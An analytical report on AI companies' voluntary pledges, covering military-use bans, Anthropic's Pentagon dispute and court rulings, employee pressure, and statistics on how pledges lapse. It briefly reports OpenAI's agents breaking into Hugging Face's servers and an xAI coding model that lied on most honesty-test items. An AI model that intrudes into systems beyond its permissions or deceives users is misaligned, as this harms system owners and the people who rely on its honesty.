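Promises not to do military work are a good test of informal pressure, because many employees and members of the public feel strongly about them and governments will pay a lot to have them removed. The best-known one, Google's, began with a staff protest. In 2017 Google started supplying AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for identifying objects in drone footage. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to leave the project and promise never to build warfare technology, and about a dozen resigned.

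That June, Google said it would let the contract expire. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms, but allowed other military work. The protesters had asked for something specific, and Google could agree without losing much money because the contract was tiny by its standards. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it may not have given up much.

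Google removed the weapons ban in February 2025, more than six and a half years after adopting it. Demis Hassabis had obtained Google's promise in 2014 to keep DeepMind's technology out of military hands. He co-wrote the post explaining the new principles, citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development. Employees and human rights groups objected, but by then staff had much less bargaining power. Google had announced 12,000 job cuts in 2023, and in 2024 it fired about 50 employees after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. About 200 people at DeepMind signed a letter in 2024 asking the lab to end its military contracts, far fewer than had protested over Maven.

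Military work had also become more valuable to Google, which had won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud programme in 2022. The Maven protesters had got Google to publish the ban but had gained no right to be consulted before Google deleted it. Keeping the ban would have required a second protest as large as the first, but the job market was worse and many of the original signatories had probably left the company.

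### Military bans at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's usage policy once banned weapons development and "military and warfare" uses. In January 2024 the company deleted the military ban but kept the one on weapons. After reporters noticed, OpenAI said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as helping the Pentagon's research agency with cybersecurity. The military ban counts as lapsed because OpenAI had presented the rewrite as a clarification of its policy.

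The objections came mainly from journalists and outside researchers, who learned of the change too late to organize against it. That December, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, to help defend against drones. Some employees raised concerns internally, but no protest on the scale of the Maven one followed. OpenAI went ahead, and in 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

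Meta's licence for its Llama models banned military use. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors, and soon extended it to several allies. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an older Llama model. Meta called that use unauthorized, but it had no practical way to stop anyone who had already downloaded the weights.

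The ban therefore restrained American agencies, which would obey a licence, much more than it restrained a foreign army. That gave Meta a reasonable argument for the exception. Critics of military AI had little leverage over the company, because few people would leave Facebook over a software licence. The ban's status is "revised".

### Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser rules than it gave commercial customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But the company always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

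In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential.

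Amodei refused two days later. Anthropic said the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on either limit (Fortune, 2026). On February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even if unrelated to defence, and formally designated it a supply chain risk in early March.

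Customers punished Anthropic for keeping a pledge. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full sanctions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It was suing the government, so it had a reason to give a high figure, but no other lab is known to have paid nearly as much to keep a pledge. The two limits therefore count as kept when tested.

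The keep-or-break condition does not easily explain this. Nobody could penalize Anthropic for giving in, so S was close to zero, while G included the Pentagon's business and the sanctions Anthropic would avoid. Its managers either valued their reputation with staff and the public enormously or cared about the limits themselves. Anthropic told the court that dropping them would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Its managers may also have doubted that Hegseth would carry out his threats, or that judges would let him.

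On the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic published the policy that removed its pause pledge. Reputation and values would have favoured keeping both that pledge and its limits on military use, so they can't fully explain why the company kept only the limits. A long pause might have left Anthropic unable to compete to build the most advanced models, whereas refusing the Pentagon cost it money but left it free to develop the next Claude. The military limits were also short, clear and already in the news, so a retreat would have been obvious.

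### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company challenged him in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court in San Francisco | Temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the first designation |
| April 8 | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case |
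| August 27 | San Francisco | Ruled that the government had acted unlawfully |
| September 25 | Washington | Upheld the second designation by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticizing it. The two limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance and praised its work. Anthropic could not change a model or shut it down once the Pentagon was using it. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his under secretaries, still negotiating with Amodei, wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

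The judges in Washington applied a different law. Their majority opinion, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the definition of a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Since Anthropic trains some restrictions into Claude, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design a model to refuse military tasks.

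By then the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the models and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). If openly declaring a limit is enough to make a supplier a security risk, any lab that hopes to sell to the Pentagon has a reason not to set one.

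Together the rulings leave part of Anthropic's original punishment in place. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. But the Washington ruling does not ban Claude from the rest of the government, and Lin struck down the order that contractors cut all ties with the company.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. Morse bases this forecast on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

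Senator Mark Warner said he was "deeply disturbed" by the reported pressure on Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity supported the company in court. Some of this support had a practical effect, as Lin cited a brief by 38 people working in AI as evidence that the sanctions would discourage others from speaking out. But OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the sanctions, so the government could replace at least some of what it was losing.

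### What Anthropic still does for the military

Anthropic's two limits still allow most military work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused the Pentagon's demand and stressed that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. He said national security agencies were using Claude extensively for tasks such as intelligence analysis.

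In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, said companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had moved from broadly prohibiting military work to seeking it. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protects only Americans. Its objection to autonomous warfare rests largely on Claude's present unreliability, so a more reliable model could remove much of the reason for it.

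Anthropic also can't check whether the Pentagon respected the limits, because they existed only in the contract and the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts. During one military operation, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor how the military was using Claude. The question annoyed officials, who later cited it as a sign of hostility, although Amodei had already told them that Anthropic did not object to that use. The record therefore shows that Anthropic refused to remove the limits, but not whether anyone crossed them.

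### How OpenAI's employees overruled its board

The most powerful staff revolt at an AI lab weakened the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, which was a safeguard. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Within five days, Altman had returned and most of the directors who removed him had left the board.

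The employees' threat to leave worked because almost all of them made it and everyone had another job waiting. If the board had let them leave, it would have controlled a company with almost no staff. The employees also had a financial motive, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale at risk.

Money may not have been the employees' main motive. Many were loyal to Altman, and the board had explained its decision so poorly that employees could honestly believe it was endangering the mission. The revolt left the wording of the pledge unchanged, but it showed future directors that they could not easily use their power against a popular chief executive.

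### What employees may tell outsiders

In May 2024, reporters revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticizing the company or mentioning that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, which for some was most of their wealth. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign and expected to lose about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

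Altman said that he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days, the company released most former employees from the terms. Public pressure worked quickly because OpenAI had little to gain from defending the terms and was trying to recruit the same kind of people they threatened. The release also helped outsiders check other pledges, because former staff could describe what they had seen with less fear of losing their equity, though they still had to keep the company's trade secrets.

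Current employees have less protection. OpenAI confirmed on October 9, 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, an outside organization. METR was investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, that July. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. Balesni wrote that the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

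The three safety researchers OpenAI fired wrote to the company's safety committees, urging it to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They also denied being the source of a recent news article about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model (Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026)).

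OpenAI gave a different account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never fired anyone for doing so. It also said it was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors. It did not describe the violations because it generally keeps employment matters private.

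Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A lab has secrets worth protecting, and an employee who works closely with outside investigators could reveal too much in good faith. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, its remaining researchers don't know which conversation with METR revealed too much, so their safest course is to say less. That makes broken promises harder to detect, including any broken promise to admit outside assessors. A written rule on what staff may tell those assessors would protect researchers who follow it and make a justified dismissal easier to defend.

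Employees have also sought new pledges. In July 2026, staff at AI companies published an open letter on pacing AI development. In September an Anthropic engineer resigned and called for a pause, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then called for slower development too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. Staff pressure may have influenced them, but some critics thought they were courting investors before their companies' stock market listings. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, warned that letting labs police themselves was "no substitute for hard law".

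### When pressure helps a pledge and when it harms one

Informal pressure seems most effective at winning a pledge or other concession when the request is specific and easy for the company to grant. The Maven protesters asked Google to leave one small contract, and OpenAI's critics asked it to stop threatening people's vested shares. Both companies gave way within months.

Protecting a pledge is harder than winning one, because people have to stay organized until keeping it becomes expensive. Google's staff could not do that for the weapons ban. Campaigners had more success when OpenAI proposed to end nonprofit control, but they had two attorneys general with legal power on their side. Anthropic's military limits survived without an enforcer, mainly because its managers wanted to keep them. Public support may have made the managers more determined, though the company had taken its position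 in private talks before most of the public heard about the dispute.

Pressure is most likely to undo a pledge when it comes from people the company needs immediately. OpenAI could not operate without its staff in November 2023, and the Pentagon could threaten Anthropic's revenue within days. The people a pledge is meant to protect seldom have that kind of power. An American worried about mass surveillance can cancel a Claude or ChatGPT subscription, but the company would lose far less money than if it lost a government contract.

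## How does a pledge end: silently, by reinterpretation or by open revision?

A company that wants to end a pledge can drop it without telling anyone (a silent lapse), keep the words but read them as requiring less (a reinterpretation), or openly change or withdraw it (an announced revision). People can press the company to keep the pledge only if they notice that it is ending.

Suppose Halden's managers have decided to take the police order. They could delete their pledge from the website overnight. They could leave it up and argue that a police training college is not a police force. Or they could post a notice that Halden will sell to police from next month, which is the only option where they tell people beforehand.

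### A rule for telling the endings apart

Outsiders can rarely see a company's motives, so the rule relies on what they can observe, starting with whether the original wording still stands. If it does, and the company defends conduct that plainly contradicts it by claiming the words mean something narrower, the pledge has ended by reinterpretation. If the company instead ignores the wording without explanation, the pledge has lapsed silently.

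When a company removes or weakens a pledge's wording, the ending counts as an announced revision if the company published a statement, by the day the change took effect, that made clear to an ordinary reader which promise had changed. Otherwise it counts as a silent lapse, even if the company explains itself once reporters ask.

These labels describe how a pledge ended and don't change its status.

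An unpublicised changelog entry counts as an announcement if it is dated, identifies the change and appears where readers of the policy would look. Anthropic's May 2025 amendment to its footnote on insiders meets this test, because the company described it on the policy's update page and linked a redline, a copy of the text with every change marked. One critic still complained that the company had quietly lowered the bar at the last minute. Anthropic did call the change "minor" and did not say how many employees the wider exemption covered.

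A new version of a policy can also contain changes that the company doesn't point out. When OpenAI updated its safety framework in April 2025, some experts praised its clearer risk categories, Fortune (2025) reported. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (those given extra training for a particular purpose) and accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Although OpenAI published the whole framework, few readers will compare two long documents line by line, so the change counts as announced only if OpenAI's own account of the update mentioned it.

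A pledge has not ended if the company restores wording it deleted, or if a newer document omits a promise that an older one still contains. OpenAI's 2026 principles, for example, omit the company's earlier promise to assist a rival, but the older document still contains it.

### The word "safely" in OpenAI's mission

American charities state their mission each year in a public tax form. In its forms for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The form for 2024, released in November 2025, dropped "safely" and the clause about financial return, and gave the mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Ebrahim, in *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, says he noticed the change while reading the form and found that only specialized outlets had reported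 it. Gioino compared all nine of OpenAI's forms in February 2026.

OpenAI mentioned safety in every form before the latest. Gioino wrote that the word "safely" had appeared in all of them, but her own list has it only in the forms for 2022 and 2023. The older ones refer to building or deploying "safe AI". In the latest form, OpenAI also stopped describing itself as unconstrained by a need to generate financial return, as it had in every earlier one. That deletion is easier to connect with its conduct than the removal of safety, because investors had just made their money conditional on the removal of their profit caps.

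OpenAI told the public that it had "rephrased" its mission to serve the same goal, but it did not point out that it had removed "safely", so this is a silent lapse under the rule. The lapse is mild because OpenAI's charter has stated the mission in almost the same words, without "safely", since 2018, and also says that the company will try to build safe AGI. OpenAI also still discusses safety when it describes the mission on its website.

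The deletion may matter more for the duties of OpenAI's directors. Under the company's agreement with California, they can consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. Ebrahim argues that it will be hard to hold them accountable for safety when the mission doesn't mention it.

### Anthropic's missing web entry

On November 19, 2024, Anthropic's web page of voluntary commitments still included the 2023 White House commitments. Anthropic removed them from the page around the end of February 2025, and the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' policies, noticed within about a week. Anthropic seemed to have given no notice, and it left up another Biden-era commitment, on sexual abuse images, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*.

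*Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (People of Color in Tech, 2025) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that the removal wasn't "a change in substance" and that the company still followed the commitments and was working on a fix. By August 28, the White House commitments were back in fourth place on Anthropic's list (Anthropic, 2025).

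An editing mistake is plausible because Anthropic had also renamed the page, and a company trying to hide its ties to Biden would probably have removed the other White House entry too. The timing still looked suspicious, since President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI only weeks earlier. Removing the entry did not end the pledge, because Anthropic had made it to the government and the web page only recorded it. The government's own archive preserves the text. Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have restored the entry if the Midas Project had not noticed it was missing.

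The White House commitments could also end without any change to their text, because they last only until regulations cover much the same issues. A company could claim that California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act has already ended them. The commitments don't specify who decides when this has happened, so a company that stops following them for this reason should have to announce it. If it doesn't, its pledge should count as lapsed.

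### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

In a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating new capabilities. It had kept its first Claude model private in 2022 and released it once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. A year after the statement, Anthropic launched Claude 3 and advertised that the largest version beat its competitors on most of the common tests.

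Some people believed Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier. One critic has written that Dario Amodei told early investors the company would not do so. Another critic, who raised the matter with many employees, recalls that they denied Anthropic had broken such a promise. They told him to hold the company to its Responsible Scaling Policy instead, because that commitment was explicit and any promise about the frontier had been vague. But in 2026 Anthropic removed the pause pledge from that policy.

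In 2023 Anthropic wrote about publishing research and demonstrating capabilities, and releasing a leading model does not plainly contradict what it wrote. A stronger promise appears only in accounts of private conversations, so it isn't a pledge as this report defines one, which must be public or contractual. If those accounts are accurate, Anthropic let investors believe in a stronger promise than it had put in writing, and employees later defended the company by citing the weaker one. People tend to remember old conversations differently, so outsiders are unlikely to settle the dispute without a message or recording from the time.

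### DeepMind's promise about patient records

DeepMind's promise about medical data was much firmer. In 2015, it began working with the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, on Streams, an app to alert doctors to patients with kidney injuries. In 2016, New Scientist revealed that the hospitals had given DeepMind access to the records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman then publicly promised that patient data would never be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services.

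In November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google's new health division. It also disbanded the independent panel it had appointed to review its health work. Critics said DeepMind had promised this would never happen. The company replied that the hospitals still controlled the records and would continue to decide how they were used.

That answer replaced a promise about Google's products with one about who controlled the data. Once Google ran Streams, the app was a Google product, and it worked by processing patient records. By the ordinary meaning of Suleyman's words, Google broke the pledge, even if nobody ever connected a record to a Google account. The hospitals had some protection, because Google needed them to agree to new contracts before it could take over, but the patients had no such say.

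### Narrow readings when a model is ready

Companies have also reinterpreted their safety rules to release a model. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model classified as "High" for cyber capability. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI's framework meant that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI said at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

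OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It admitted that it could not measure this ability robustly. Adler and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

Google made a similar argument that month about an updated version of Deep Think, a mode for difficult reasoning problems. The update scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after any "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said the Gemini 3 Pro evaluations still applied, then added that Google had done further safety tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

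In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. One week later, it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 percent of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to models designed for coding. Gallagher classifies this as ignoring the rules, but under the rule used here it counts as a reinterpretation because xAI offered a narrower reading. A later model scored 49 percent, just under the limit, so the limit may have had some influence.

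### How fully companies explain an open revision

A redline is the best record of what changed, but it doesn't show why. On its update page, Anthropic links redlines for four small revisions of its policy but none for version 3.0, the rewrite that removed the pause pledge. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, but without one, readers had to work out for themselves what had happened to each old promise or rely on someone like GovAI to do it.

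Changelogs are easier to read, but the company chooses what to mention and how to describe it. Anthropic has promised to log every later change to its policy, so an unlogged change would itself break a promise.

For version 3.0, Anthropic published a blog post explaining its reasons at length. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, also told TIME in an interview that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". An interviewer can raise topics a company would rather avoid, but an interview is a poor guide to a policy's exact wording.

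Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* pointed out that neither the announcement nor the interview mentioned the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic. The omission is only weak evidence of a hidden motive, because Hegseth's ultimatum came on the day the new policy appeared, too late to have prompted a full rewrite. However, the two sides had been arguing since the previous autumn.

### How to detect each ending

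To find a silent lapse, a researcher needs a dated copy of the old text. The Internet Archive saves copies of many web pages, and software can mark the differences between two versions. Tax forms are especially useful because a company can't quietly edit one that is already public. A dated quotation may be enough where no copy survives, as it was for the word "safely", which is now missing from OpenAI's founding announcement.

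Companies can help by keeping their own archives. Anthropic now links an archived copy of its commitments page for each half-year since January 2025. With two copies a year, readers could still miss that an entry disappeared for a few weeks.

A reinterpretation leaves the pledge's wording unchanged, so comparing versions won't reveal it. The researcher has to compare the company's current explanation of the pledge with the one it gave when it made the pledge. For an announced revision, the researcher can check the redline against the company's summary to see whether the summary left anything out.

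### Why silent lapses are undercounted

In the study of corporate climate targets described earlier, about 200 failures, or roughly 70 percent of the total, may have gone unannounced. This estimate assumes that the companies that went silent failed as often as the researchers' checks suggest.

Nobody seems to have a full list of AI labs' pledges and a consistent way to check them, so most investigations begin when somebody happens to notice a change. A promised act that never happens is even harder to spot than a deletion, because it need not change any text. OpenAI's failure to provide the fifth of its computing power it had promised is one example.

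### Do a pledge's features predict how it ends?

Companies would probably reinterpret vague pledges, which leave the most room for argument, and silently drop pledges that nobody monitors. A precise pledge that many people are watching would probably end in an open revision, because the company could not reinterpret it or drop it unnoticed.

| Pledge | Wording | Outside scrutiny | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
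| OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity "safely" | Vague | Little | Silent lapse |
| OpenAI's 20 percent of computing power | Fairly precise | Almost impossible | Silent lapse |
| OpenAI's ban on military uses | Fairly precise | Some | Silent lapse |
| DeepMind's separation of patient data from Google | Fairly precise | Close | Reinterpretation |
| OpenAI's misalignment safeguards | Fairly precise | Close | Reinterpretation |
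| xAI's limit on lying | Precise number, unclear scope | Close | Reinterpretation |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | Fairly precise | Close | Announced revision |

The prediction about silent lapses fits the cases fairly well, though reporters soon noticed the missing military ban. The prediction about reinterpretation fits poorly, because none of the three reinterpreted pledges was vague about what the company had to do. The companies instead disputed which models, products or data their pledges covered. A company may not need to reinterpret a vague pledge, since it can act as it likes without plainly contradicting it.

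Timing may explain more about how a pledge ends. OpenAI and xAI each had a model to release, and reinterpreting a rule takes much less time than formally revising it. Anthropic removed its pause pledge before any model had forced it to choose between pausing and breaking the pledge. These seven cases are known because someone documented them, so they can suggest patterns but can't show how common each ending is.

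### Does open revision deserve credit?

One critic of Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite thought the company had broken promises people relied on, but still thanked it for announcing the change in advance. He thought this was much better than changing the policy quietly just before a release. Openness lets employees, investors and governments adjust their plans. If people punish an open revision as harshly as a hidden one, companies will have less reason to be open.

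Other critics answer that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once the policies became inconvenient. On this view, the company's later promises only describe what it currently intends to do.

Anthropic deserves credit for its honesty, but that is no reason to trust its next promise as much as the last. If Halden openly announces that it will start selling to police, it has told its customers the truth, but they would still be unwise to rely on its next "never". How far trust should fall depends on the reason for the change. Anthropic's reason was competition, which applies to any promise that might put it behind its rivals, so people should discount those promises heavily. That reason applies much less to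 its limits on military use, which it kept the same week at great expense.

Advance notice would have made Anthropic's openness more useful. Version 3.0 took effect the day the company announced it, so people who had relied on the old policy had no chance to object first. A promise of, say, six months' notice before weakening any pledge would have given them that chance. Kydland and Prescott suggested a similar delay for policy rules.

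## Which features matter most when all the pledges are scored together?

OpenAI's promise that its nonprofit would stay in control still stands. It had an enforcer, but it was also precise, expensive to make and binding from the first day, so any of these four features could explain why it lasted. Scoring many pledges on all four gives a better idea of which matters most.

The table scores 18 pledges by the four main companies. The selection and scores are this report's own. Wording is specific if an ordinary reader could tell what would break the pledge, and by when if timing matters. A pledge was costly if the company gave up substantial revenue, control or options when it made the pledge. Its trigger was near if the pledge applied at once or seemed likely to apply within about two years. An enforcer counts only if it had both the power to punish a breach and a reason to do so.

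| Company and pledge | Year | Wording | Cost when made | Trigger | Enforcer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: encourage publication | 2015 | Vague | Cheap | Near | None | Revised |
| OpenAI: nonprofit without investors | 2015 | Specific | Costly | Near | None | Revised |
| OpenAI: stand aside for a rival | 2018 | Vague | Cheap | Distant | None | Untested |
| OpenAI: cap on investors' returns | 2019 | Specific | Cheap | Distant | None | Revised |
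| OpenAI: nonprofit control | 2019 | Specific | Costly | Near | Yes | Kept |
| OpenAI: 20 percent of computing power | 2023 | Specific | Cheap | Near | None | Lapsed |
| Anthropic: tests every three months | 2023 | Specific | Cheap | Near | None | Broken |
| Anthropic: pause at higher safety levels | 2023 | Specific | Cheap | Distant | None | Revised |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards against misuse | 2023 | Specific | Cheap | Near | None | Kept |
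| Anthropic: ASL-3 security against theft | 2023 | Specific | Cheap | Near | None | Revised |
| Anthropic: two limits on military use | 2024 | Specific | Cheap | Near | None | Kept |
| Anthropic: sabotage reports | 2025 | Specific | Cheap | Near | None | Kept |
| Google: no military use of DeepMind's technology | 2014 | Specific | Cheap | Near | None | Broken |
| Google DeepMind: patient data kept from Google | 2016 | Specific | Cheap | Near | None | Broken |
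| Google: no AI weapons | 2018 | Specific | Cheap | Near | None | Revised |
| Google: safety reports for major models | 2023 | Vague | Cheap | Near | None | Kept |
| Meta: no military use of Llama | 2023 | Specific | Cheap | Near | None | Revised |
| Meta: open models | 2024 | Vague | Cheap | Near | None | Revised |

"Kept" means "kept when tested", and only these pledges count as survivors. Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge before it came due, so that pledge counts as a failure. OpenAI's promise to stand aside is undecided, so it isn't counted. Of the remaining 17 pledges, five survived.

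### Survival by feature

| Feature | Survived with it | Survived without it | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | 1 of 1 (100%) | 4 of 16 (25%) | +75 |
| Near trigger | 5 of 15 (33%) | 0 of 2 (0%) | +33 |
| Costly when made | 1 of 2 (50%) | 4 of 15 (27%) | +23 |
| Specific wording | 4 of 14 (29%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | −5 |

Having an enforcer scores far above the other features, but that result is based on a single pledge. If the five surviving pledges had been picked at random from the 17, that pledge would have been among them 29 percent of the time (5 ÷ 17).

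Two enforceable promises outside the table were also kept. SoftBank kept its undertakings about Arm, and OpenAI met a deadline in its agreement with California, which gave its nonprofit a year to add a director with no seat on the company's board. It appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on September 9, 2026, about six weeks early, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site. The site calls this the bare minimum because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. Enforcement may get a company to do only what the terms require.

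Specific wording makes almost no difference to whether a pledge counts as surviving. That is compatible with the theory, because the table counts pledges that companies rewrote early as failures, along with broken ones. Of the 14 specific pledges, companies openly revised six and broke or dropped four.

Companies also remove precise wording from pledges they otherwise keep. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of safety frameworks and found that companies repeatedly removed numbers from their danger thresholds. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once gave the example of doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024. The next version mentioned only "historical rates".

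### The undecided pledge

Statisticians call a case censored if they stopped observing it before its outcome was known. The standard method counts such a case while it was under observation and then removes it, without guessing how it would have ended.

Suppose ten companies make the same pledge. Two break it in the first year, and three others pledged only a year ago, so nothing is known about their second year. One of the remaining five breaks it in the second year. The estimated chance that a pledge lasts two years is 8/10 × 4/5, or 64 percent. Ignoring the three recent pledges would give 4 out of 7, or 57 percent, and counting them as kept would give 7 out of 10, or 70 percent.

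This method assumes that the undecided cases are otherwise like the rest. OpenAI's promise to stand aside breaks that assumption, because its remote trigger is the reason its outcome is unknown. It is safer to leave the promise out and check how its outcome could change the result. If OpenAI eventually kept it, one of three pledges with distant triggers would have survived, the same rate as for pledges with near triggers, and the 33-point advantage of a near trigger would disappear.

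### How much could be chance?

Five survivors out of 17 is 29 percent. Zhu uses a formula for small samples called the Wilson interval, which works here too. With a survival rate p among n pledges, and z = 1.96 for the usual 95 percent level, the limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If these 17 pledges were a random draw from a much larger set, the true survival rate could be as low as 13 percent or as high as 53 percent.

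They are not a random sample, though, and the total is probably too low because broken promises get more attention. This affects Zhu's figures less because they cover whole documents. Across twelve revisions by seven developers, Zhu traced about 540 commitments, counting a commitment again each time a company revised the document. In 230 cases, or 43 percent, the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The other 57 percent stayed at least as strong as before. That measures only survival on paper, and most of those commitments may never have required a sacrifice.

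### Entries that could be scored differently

The most important doubtful entry is nonprofit control. OpenAI's nonprofit still appoints the company's board, but employees forced the nonprofit to take Sam Altman back in 2023, and some readers would say the pledge failed then. The cap on investors' returns had counterparties, but they gained from its removal. Anthropic's trustees could count as an enforcer for all six of the company's pledges. They are not counted here because they cannot veto the safety policy and there is no public sign that they have threatened to punish a breach.

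Anthropic's pause pledge could count as vague. The original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said the safety levels "implicitly" required a pause, and Anthropic had not yet defined the higher levels.

Anthropic refused to drop its military limits, but it can't show that the Pentagon respected them. According to the Future of Life Institute, when Dario Amodei was asked about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use was within Anthropic's limits because a human made the final decision.

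Each row below changes one judgement and leaves the others alone. The figures are differences in survival, in percentage points.

| Change to the scoring | Enforcer | Near trigger | Costly | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
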